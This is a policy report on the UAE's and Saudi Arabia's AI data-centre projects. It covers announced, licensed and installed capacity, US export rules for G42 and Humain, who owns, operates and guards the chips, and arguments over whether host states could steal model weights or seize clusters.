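# AI data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and the dispute over their security

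## What the UAE and Saudi Arabia are building, and how much of it exists

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building AI data centres that would rank among the largest outside the United States. Both rely on American chips, whose export the US government controls, and on American companies as partners and customers. The biggest project, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, dates from President Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed AI company, Humain, that month. Critics fear that a Gulf government could steal or seize advanced AI systems running in its territory, or let the technology reach China. Supporters see a chance to tie two rich states to American technology. A war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which began in February 2026, has damaged several data centres in the region. The stakes today depend partly on how much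 hardware is installed, which is far less than the announcements suggest.

### Clusters, watts and the reasons for building

An AI cluster is many AI chips wired together so they can work on one model. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the main supplier. Training a leading model uses many thousands of them for weeks or months. The same kind of cluster then runs the finished model for users.

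Developers give the size of a cluster in watts because electricity is often the hardest thing to get, and because the figure still applies after the chips are replaced. *Data centers*, a directory kept by the research group Epoch AI, compares 50 megawatts (MW) with the needs of a small city like Albany, New York, and 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), with those of San Diego. Its 99 sites together have 15.7 GW of "IT power", the power that reaches the computers. Cooling and other overheads add 20–50%. When developers promise "a gigawatt" in a press release, they may mean the power for the computers or for the whole site, and they often don't specify which.

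Both states depend largely on oil and gas and want other sources of growth. The 2026 article *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (roughly, "Gulf data centre projects go ahead despite the risks of war"), in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية, called the projects central to that effort and said the two countries offer developers land and plentiful energy. They also have capital. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) put the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the Saudi state's investment arm, at $900 billion.

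Influence is harder to document as a motive, though the sales pitch suggests it may be one. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for fast service. Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, wants AI services to become an Emirati export. But EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) noted that G42 had named no overseas customers and published no revenue forecast.

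Local opposition and grid constraints give American companies their own reasons to look abroad. In *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, Jesse Marks cited a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area. He also cited an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned projects.

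Each country has three different capacity totals, and much of the confusion about the Gulf projects comes from mixing them. *Announced* capacity is what a government or company says it will build. *Licensed* capacity is the number of chips the US Commerce Department has approved for export to a named buyer. *Installed* capacity is what is in a building, powered and working, which excludes finished halls without chips and chips in a warehouse.

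### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 GW of data centres on ten square miles in the emirate of Abu Dhabi, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. G42 is building the campus, and American companies help to operate it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. The U.S. Department of Commerce said the computing power was for American "hyperscalers" (the few companies that run the largest clouds) and other approved cloud providers.

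*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that the full five-gigawatt campus could draw as much as a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand. After Iranian attacks, officials are now considering spreading most of the campus across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

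Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the campus and the part with a published price, $30 billion according to The Straits Times. It is named after Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing the site, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate the cluster. Nvidia is supplying the chips, and the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners. In return, the UAE promised to invest in Stargate's American sites. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 is likely to own the chips and OpenAI to use them. If so, an Emirati company will own both the building and the hardware, while American companies operate the cluster.

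It is not clear whether anyone will train frontier models at Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes Stargate as a whole as "frontier-scale compute capacity", but the uses it lists for the UAE are applications of finished models in government, energy, healthcare, education and transport. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has likewise talked about connecting every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. These plans sound like running models for customers, but neither statement rules out training, and the same chips can do both.

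In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks to bring Google, Microsoft and the chip companies AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm into the rest of the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is running. OpenAI originally promised it for 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that backs G42, narrowed that to the third quarter of 2026. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, reported that more than 5,000 workers were then on the site. About a year after the groundbreaking, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the UAE said that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and that the 200 MW would come online soon. In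 June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the opening "before the end of this year". In late October, after the third quarter had ended, G42 still expected a start in 2026 but gave no date.

Epoch AI, in an update of 23 November 2026, lists the site's current power as 0 MW and projects 200 MW for December 2026 and the full gigawatt for January 2028. The current figure is uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, too early to show whether G42 installed chips in the autumn of 2026. It shows two partly built buildings and no clear evidence of work on others. The lack of an announcement is probably better evidence that the site hasn't opened, since the partners would have every reason to publicise an opening. Epoch based its December projection on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which was itself delayed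 by more than a year.

### Humain

The Saudi programme consists of targets, sites and supply deals that are hard to add up. In September 2026 Humain was aiming for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, Hancock wrote. Two months later Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gave the 2030 goal as 3 GW of data centre capacity. Humain may have raised its target, or one figure may cover only the computers and the other whole buildings; neither article explains the gap. Both 2030 targets are far above the 467 MW that all Saudi data centres, including ordinary ones with no AI chips, had in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021.

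Humain's deals with Nvidia mostly specify maximum amounts. In May 2025 Nvidia said that Humain planned to build up to 500 MW of data centre capacity over five years, starting with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. The GB300 is a Blackwell-generation system that also appears in the American export approvals. In November 2025 Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs, some of them in the United States.

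The October 2026 plan is much smaller and more specific. It would add up to 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the breakdown. Humain would begin installing 14 MW of Blackwell-family B300 servers in the last quarter of 2026. Another 70 MW would use Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, with target dates between June and August 2027, but this part still depended on final agreements. Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counts towards its earlier targets or adds to them.

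Humain also has partnerships with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported at the end of August that the AWS cloud project was ready to launch during 2026. Systems using hardware from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, have been live since August 2026. They are the best candidate for capacity already installed in either country's new programme, though their size in megawatts is unclear.

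Construction is at an early stage. Humain and the developer DataVolt have begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of that 100 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. Humain put a 100 MW site in Riyadh out to tender only in October, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the contract at $1 billion. A 6 GW campus also has an infrastructure contractor, under what MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) calls "early contractor involvement", which normally means that the builder joins while the design is still open.

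PIF has financed most of Humain's growth so far, but it now wants its companies to rely less on state money, Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock. Saudi Aramco, the national oil company, has taken 49% of Humain, and PIF keeps 51%. Humain also wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors and to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Davis worries about the timing of the listing, because Humain would go public with most of its spending still to come.

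Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates argued to Hancock that both Humain and G42 use outside capital to protect their access to American chips. G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

A loan from November 2026 is a better guide to the real pace of building than the gigawatt targets. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million in two parts. Up to $293 million is for about 25 MW of GPUs, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW. Building the grid first makes sense if connections take longest, but for the moment this lender is financing forty times as much grid capacity as computing capacity.

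### From megawatts to chips

Export licences count chips and building plans count watts, so comparing them takes a conversion. Humain's October plan supplies one, because it equates 84 MW with about 27,000 GPUs:

84,000 kW ÷ 27,000 GPUs ≈ 3.1 kW per GPU

Each GPU needs 3.1 kW, more than the chip alone draws, because it also needs its share of ordinary processors, networking and possibly cooling. At that rate, 200 MW can power about 64,000 GPUs and 1 GW about 320,000.

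In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, as Kamel reported, and it gave Humain the same allowance. If one GB300 is one GPU, 35,000 of them would need about 109 MW, a little over half the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase and about a ninth of the whole cluster's.

However, 35,000 GB300s could mean 70,000 GPUs, because in Nvidia's large racks a GB300 "superchip" joins one ordinary processor to two GPUs. That many GPUs would need about 218 MW, enough to fill the first phase.

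The number of GPUs a site can power also depends on the chip generation. Humain's 14 MW of B300 servers holds about 6,000 GPUs, or 2.3 kW each, while its 70 MW of Vera Rubin holds about 21,000, or 3.3 kW each. A 200 MW site would therefore take about 86,000 GPUs at the B300 rate and 60,000 at the Rubin rate. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) gives an expected 100,000 Nvidia chips for the first phase, or 2 kW each for 200 MW. The B300 rate is probably the fairer one for the licences, because GB300s belong to the Blackwell generation. It gives 82 MW for 35,000 GPUs and 163 MW for 70,000. At any of these rates, the November 2025 allowance would need far less than a gigawatt.

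Electrical capacity is also a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to match about 253,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip commonly used for comparison. It expects the full gigawatt to match about 2 million, which is eight times the computing power for five times the electricity, because the later halls would get newer chips.

The 35,000 is no longer a ceiling for the UAE. Hancock reported that an American rule change in July 2026 lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. Saudi Arabia has no such status yet. Epoch AI interprets reported export agreements as allowing G42 or Oracle about 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year. If each chip is one GPU, filling 1 GW at 3.1 kW per GPU would take a little over three years. The figures below exclude Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, for which it has its own export licences.

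| Capacity | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE (May 2025) | 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 (September 2026, Hancock); 3 GW by 2030 (November 2026, Arab News) |
| Licensed | G42: up to 35,000 GB300s, roughly 80–220 MW (November 2025); no licence needed from July 2026 until 2027, total purchases unknown | Humain: up to 35,000 GB300s, roughly 80–220 MW (November 2025); later approvals unknown |
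| Installed | Stargate UAE: 0 MW (23 November 2026, Epoch AI); number of chips delivered unknown | Humain: AMD systems live since August 2026, size unknown; Nvidia systems unknown |

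## Who controls the chips: the American conditions

The US government influences the Gulf clusters mainly through export law and the Gulf states' need for newer chips every year or two. It neither owns nor runs the clusters. Whether its influence amounts to control depends on what the word means, because different parties can hold the four separate powers involved.

### Four kinds of control

The owner of the chips can sell them, borrow against them or choose the next tenant. The operator holds the administrator accounts, and so decides what software runs and who may log in. A government with jurisdiction can legally give orders to the owner or the operator, and two governments can have jurisdiction at once. The people who staff and guard the building have physical custody, so they could switch off a machine or carry it away.

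| | Microsoft-owned data centre in the UAE | Stargate UAE | Humain chips rented to an American firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Microsoft | Probably G42 | Humain |
| Operator | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle | The tenant, Humain or both, depending on the contract |
| Jurisdiction | US and UAE | US and UAE | US and Saudi Arabia |
| Custody of the building | Microsoft | Khazna, a G42 company | Humain or its contractor |

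Even at the Microsoft site, the most American of the three, the company controls only who enters. Emirati police control the street outside, and Microsoft has to obey both Emirati and American law.

At Stargate UAE, OpenAI's protection against its landlord would be a contract, and the partners have not published one.

Besides the 50 MW for its unnamed American customer, Humain has a 500 MW project with xAI. The project will use Nvidia chips, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. A tenant that rents whole machines from Humain can install its own software and keep the passwords, but Humain's technicians would still replace broken parts and could cut the power. If the tenant buys a finished cloud service instead, Humain also holds the administrator accounts. In both cases, Humain keeps the chips if the tenant leaves.

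American export law still applies to chips after they leave the United States. The current rule for the UAE, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), covers the first shipment, re-exports to other countries and transfers inside the UAE. An unapproved company in Abu Dhabi therefore can't lawfully take over G42's chips without American permission. But the United States needs the host government's cooperation to enforce this inside a foreign data centre.

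### G42, China and Microsoft

G42's past links with China explain much of the American caution. G42 had worked with the telecoms company Huawei and the genomics company BGI. Both Gulf states had built deep technology ties with Chinese firms, often because the United States hesitated to work with the two states at the highest level, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

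In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the House select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42 and consider export restrictions on it. He alleged that the company had ties to Huawei, BGI and companies connected with the Chinese military. G42 rejected the allegations. It had already begun replacing Chinese hardware, and in February its investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings.

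Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 that April. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. The board seat lets Microsoft see G42's plans and gives it one vote on them, but not a veto.

The companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as a binding framework between two private companies, which they drew up in close consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards in several areas:

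- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- "know your customer" checks, meaning that a cloud provider verifies who is renting its computers

Microsoft says it consulted members of both parties in Congress, changed its agreement with G42 in response, and built a compliance system based on industry auditing standards. In July 2024, two Republican committee chairs still asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China before the partnership went further.

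The agreement gives Microsoft the right to object if G42 breaks its promises. But Microsoft would have strong reasons to keep a dispute quiet, since it plans to invest $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42.

### From chip caps to approved buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules and issues the licences. It sorts countries into lettered groups, and in October 2023 it extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to several more groups. The UAE came under the requirement because it was in group D:4, a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

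ECFR says the effect was to bar both Gulf states from buying Nvidia's flagship chips, and that Chinese suppliers stepped in with AI platforms that had few or no limits on their use. Microsoft, however, was one of the few companies to obtain licences for the UAE under President Joe Biden, and it built up computing power there equal to that of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip.

In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, the rule extended the licence requirement worldwide and set strict chip limits for most countries, including the UAE. The standard cap was roughly 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies. Epoch AI expects the finished Stargate UAE to have the computing power of about 2 million H100s, forty times that cap.

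The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May, the day the Abu Dhabi campus was unveiled. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls this a gamble that the revenue and innovation from competing with Chinese suppliers will outweigh a higher risk of leaks to adversaries. The worldwide requirement was still in the regulations in July 2026, but BIS was enforcing it only in certain country groups and against companies with a headquarters or parent in China or another listed country. BIS could presumably tighten the policy again by changing its guidance.

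The US–UAE framework of May 2025 replaced caps on chip exports with security commitments. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the UAE committed to "stringent measures" against diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to unauthorised users. The two governments also agreed to strengthen know-your-customer checks on users of the computing power.

Licences followed slowly. In September 2025 Microsoft received approval to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, this time as GB300s, which brought the total under its two sets of licences to 81,900. An H100 does a little over three times the arithmetic of an A100, so the total is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s, or a tenth of the computing power Epoch AI expects from the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE.

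Those chips were for an American owner, but the 35,000-chip allowances of 19 November 2025 went to G42 and Humain themselves. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, Mohammed Soliman called the amount modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips he estimated a gigawatt of computing capacity would need, but he thought the legal precedent mattered more.

### The rule of July 2026

BIS went much further on 10 July 2026, when it moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, whose members get some of the most generous export terms. Freifeld of Reuters noted that the UAE is the only member of A:5 outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which supplier countries coordinate their rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justified the upgrade partly by the country's support for the American campaign against Iran. That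 support is a reason to reward an ally, but it is little evidence that the country's data centres are secure.

For AI chips, the UAE's new status is less sweeping than it sounds. The licence requirement remains, and BIS waives it only when the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. As The National Law Review (2026) pointed out, press reports often described this wrongly as an end to licensing. The list includes:

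- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the approved list, so Stargate UAE can probably fill its data halls with chips without new licences while G42's approval lasts. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

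Under the rule, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they have not become "U.S. companies" by the April deadline. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, wrote that G42 had nine months to become American, which is stricter than the rule's wording. The rule doesn't define "U.S. companies", so it is unclear whether a majority of American shareholders would be enough or whether G42 would have to move its headquarters. G42 has discussed the sale of a majority stake with American companies. A sale would change who ultimately owns the chips and might strengthen American jurisdiction, but the buildings would still be in Abu Dhabi.

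### What the recipients owe in return

Little is public about the most important conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says the November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but doesn't list them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still discussing the requirements with G42 and Humain when it announced the approvals.

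The July 2026 rule's entry for G42 has an expiry date but no security or reporting conditions. The earlier terms presumably still apply to chips that G42 bought under the November approval, but the rule does not extend them to chips that G42 now buys without a licence. An unpublished agreement may do so.

The public record also contains little about China. G42's sale of its Chinese holdings was the company's own commitment, and the July rule doesn't require G42 to avoid Chinese investments or keep Chinese equipment out of its buildings. Separate American restrictions on particular end users and end uses still apply.

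BIS said in July that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise, as part of the bargain, to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. In principle, each expansion in Abu Dhabi would come with Emirati money for one in the United States. BIS gave no amounts or deadlines and didn't explain what counts as a match. The Federal Register puts Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, but that figure covers every industry, so it doesn't show whether the UAE is keeping this promise.

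### Finding and punishing a breach

Exporters do much of the checking. The law firm Skadden's guide to the July rule, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), tells them to confirm that the recipient and all end users are on the approved list. They must also keep records and continue to screen for sanctions and forbidden uses. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE and says it works closely with local authorities.

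That is a small presence for a programme of this size. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, says that BIS had layoffs in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, after years of reports that it was short of money and staff. An inspector can at least notice a missing rack of chips. In November, Rainey (2026) wrote in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them* that Nvidia processors had recently turned up in China despite the American ban. Whether or not they passed through the Gulf, they show that chips can be diverted despite the present checks.

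Remote use is harder to catch, because a customer in China can rent a cluster in Abu Dhabi without any chip leaving the building. Mattone reported that critics feared G42's computing power could be rented to Beijing. The July rule requires approval of all end users of the hardware but has no provision on renting out computing time over the internet. The know-your-customer promises of 2025 are meant to cover that gap, but they work only if the operator can identify who is behind shell companies and has a reason to turn away a paying customer. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, rejected some commentary on the rule as "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security.

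Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. But an American prosecutor would have trouble enforcing these penalties against a senior Emirati official. The more credible punishment is to cut off chip sales, which BIS could do by removing G42 from the approved list or letting its approval lapse.

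### Leverage and its limits

The case for the deals depends on that threat. A cluster loses value as newer chips appear, so a government that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying from American suppliers. Soliman argues that the approvals keep the Gulf's growth "anchored to the American technology stack". On this view, refusing to sell would give up that leverage and leave the market to China.

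The argument is plausible, but it depends on Washington being willing to stop deliveries. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that without effective governance and sustained leverage the Gulf projects could be American "in name only". American leverage also shrinks as chips arrive, because G42 could keep using an installed cluster for years after a cut-off. The UAE has leverage too, because the United States wants Emirati investment and military help, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle would lose business if relations broke down.

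Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) say in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for the July rule. G42 had an obvious incentive to accept tougher terms in exchange for licence-free purchases, but the administration hasn't shown that G42 did so.

Secrecy about the terms bothers supporters of the deals as well as critics. Soliman wants BIS to publish the security requirements so that companies know what to build. The American Security Project also wants them clarified, and suggests that they include American cybersecurity standards and regular reports on security measures. Outsiders can't judge how strict a licence is without knowing how often G42 must report, who audits it and what would cause it to lose its approval. There is a fair reason to keep the layout of a guarded building secret, but it doesn't apply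 to these terms.

Business ties between Emirati investors and President Trump's family add to the suspicion. Under the July rule, licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, are to receive favourable review. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (CNBC, 2026) reports that MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to the dollar) issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. Stablecoin issuers typically earn interest on the money that backs their tokens. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the rule and called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it. The White House has repeatedly denied any conflict of interest and says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. The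 payment and the favourable treatment are both on record, but they don't prove that one led to the other.

### The threats of November 2026

In November 2026, after upheaval at Nvidia, lawmakers pushed to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act, Hancock reported. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would in its original form require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That would help BIS find smuggled hardware, but it wouldn't reveal who was renting a cluster remotely.

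On 20 November Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reported his argument that China would otherwise "take all of them". He admitted that he hadn't yet told his own officials. He singled out only one project, in Finland, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026), and didn't say which companies would pay or when.

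The threat is hard to reconcile with the July rule, which clears eight American companies to bring chips into the UAE. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treated the threat as a new policy risk for a $153 billion regional pipeline. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggested that the uncertainty could give Gulf technology companies an advantage.

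The design of any tax would strongly affect who controls the chips. A levy on American companies that build abroad would apply to a data centre that Microsoft owns, but it might not apply to chips that Humain buys and rents to an American tenant. In that case American firms would have a reason to rent from Gulf owners, and Emiratis and Saudis would own more of the chips and buildings.

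## Could the host state steal or seize advanced AI? Aschenbrenner's argument and the replies

The best-known case against Gulf clusters came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting an investment firm when he published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The series mentions such clusters only briefly. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he urged Americans to build at home, "not in dictatorships that offer easy money". In an interview released the same day, Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he asked "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" and gave most of his reasons for opposing the clusters.

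He was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and about the far more capable "superintelligence" he expected soon afterwards. His argument has five premises:

1. The clusters that companies were planning in 2024, for three to five years later, may be the ones that train or run AGI.
2. A host government can more easily steal the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and could pass them to China.
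3. It can seize the chips.
4. Even if it does neither, the possibility gives it leverage.
5. The United States can build the same capacity at home, chiefly with natural gas.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the clusters should be in the United States or in allied democracies. He based this on what a host state could do, not on any record of Gulf governments stealing models or seizing data centres.

### How close is AGI?

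Aschenbrenner's best guess was that AGI would come from a cluster of about 10 GW, which he expected in 2028. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast's assumptions needed more scrutiny. If AGI is decades away, a data centre in Abu Dhabi is mostly a commercial asset and the comparison with the Manhattan Project fails.

But the security argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving by 2028. A model is worth stealing once it gives its owner a serious military or intelligence advantage, and some models may already do so. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. He also cited the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI models had become tools of "global and national strategic consequence". Amodei has a commercial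 interest in presenting his products as powerful, but a spy agency would want a model with those hacking abilities whether or not it counts as AGI.

Today's choice of sites would still matter after a delay of a few years. Operators replace chips every three to six years, but the land and power lines stay, so a country that hosts a large cluster in 2028 will probably host its successor.

### Stealing the weights

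If OpenAI serves its best model from Abu Dhabi, a complete copy of the model's weights has to be there, and the host state has ways to reach it that a foreign hacker lacks. Its agents could tamper with equipment during construction, pressure local technicians or arrive with a court order. Some chips can help by keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside the processor. But in *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, Aschenbrenner warned that attackers regularly defeat hardware encryption through side channels, which are clues such as a chip's timing or power use.

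However, thieves may not need to target a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Aschenbrenner admitted to Patel that stealing from American labs was "extremely easy". According to an American indictment, a Google employee took AI code by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving it as PDFs. Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought might have the best security of any lab, rated itself at level zero on a scale where level four meant resistance to state attackers.

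*AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights*, a forum post, puts most labs at security level two or three of five. It says that stopping the most capable states requires level five, which could take five years of research and development. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that even data centres in the United States could contain Chinese-made "trojan horses" if a project is built with existing supply chains.

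A data centre in the Gulf probably makes it only slightly easier for China to steal advanced AI at present, since Chinese spies can already steal it from offices in San Francisco without Emirati help. It helps the UAE and Saudi Arabia more, because their own hackers are presumably weaker than China's.

Location will also matter more as the labs improve their security. Aschenbrenner says that keeping out state attackers requires, among other things, data centres cut off from outside networks, guards as strong as those at a secure military base, vetted staff and constant testing by the National Security Agency. The American government could arrange all of this in Texas, but in Abu Dhabi it would need permission from the UAE government, the same government it was guarding against.

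One possible compromise is to train models in the United States and use the Gulf only for inference (running finished models). OpenAI's published plans for Stargate UAE fit that description. Aschenbrenner argued that training and inference are hard to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the training is running the model. Owners could also link inference sites into a training cluster later. He wanted the same security for both, partly because he expected companies to run automated AI researchers on their inference chips.

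Aschenbrenner is right that training and inference sites both hold the weights. But a training site also needs at least some of the methods a lab uses to train its models, which he called algorithmic secrets, and an inference site does not. He thought in 2024 that these secrets mattered even more than weights for the time being, so his own argument gives a reason to prefer an inference cluster in the Gulf to a training cluster. A lab could lower the risk further by keeping its newest model out of the region, though customers who had paid for the best model would presumably object.

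A stolen model also becomes outdated. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) note in *The Compute Coalition* that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive, so a local copy falls behind once its developer stops supporting it. This would make an ordinary chatbot less useful to a thief. But Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research, because the thief could use it to produce the updates.

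### Seizing the chips

Since G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, a seizure there might not look like nationalisation. G42 would only have to lock out OpenAI and Oracle, which could start as a contract dispute. The location checks in the Chip Security Act wouldn't detect this, because the chips wouldn't have moved.

After a seizure, the locked-out companies could delete their models if they acted in time. The host would then need stolen weights or a model that anyone can download. It would also lose American spare parts, software updates and new chips, and perhaps American military protection, which matters because Iran has been attacking data centres in the region. Seizure therefore looks like a very bad choice for a government that wants to sell AI services for decades.

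Aschenbrenner was worried about a different situation, in which AI is about to decide the balance of power and a few months of using it are worth more to the host state than the alliance. The threat of a cut-off is a good deterrent in normal times but a weaker one in that kind of emergency, because installed chips would keep working.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that non-democratic governments could expropriate large data centres and use the AI inside for their own ends. But he ranked these governments third among potential abusers of AI, after the Chinese government and the democracies that lead in AI, because running frontier models doesn't give a country the ability to develop better ones. He thought such data centres posed little risk unless they were very large, and he advised caution about putting ones that size in countries with weak legal safeguards.

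### The 3-to-1 example

To show why size matters, Aschenbrenner asked Patel to suppose that a quarter of all computing power was in Middle Eastern dictatorships. If the total is 100 units, American companies can use all 100 before a seizure. Afterwards they have 75 and the Gulf governments have 25, a ratio of 3 to 1.

Patel asked why the ratio should matter if what counts is having enough AI researchers to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Aschenbrenner answered that if the American side had 100 million AI scientists, the other would have 33 million, which might be enough to develop new biological weapons. But this argument depends on how many scientists are enough, and if 33 million is far more than that, a lead of 10 to 1 wouldn't protect anyone either.

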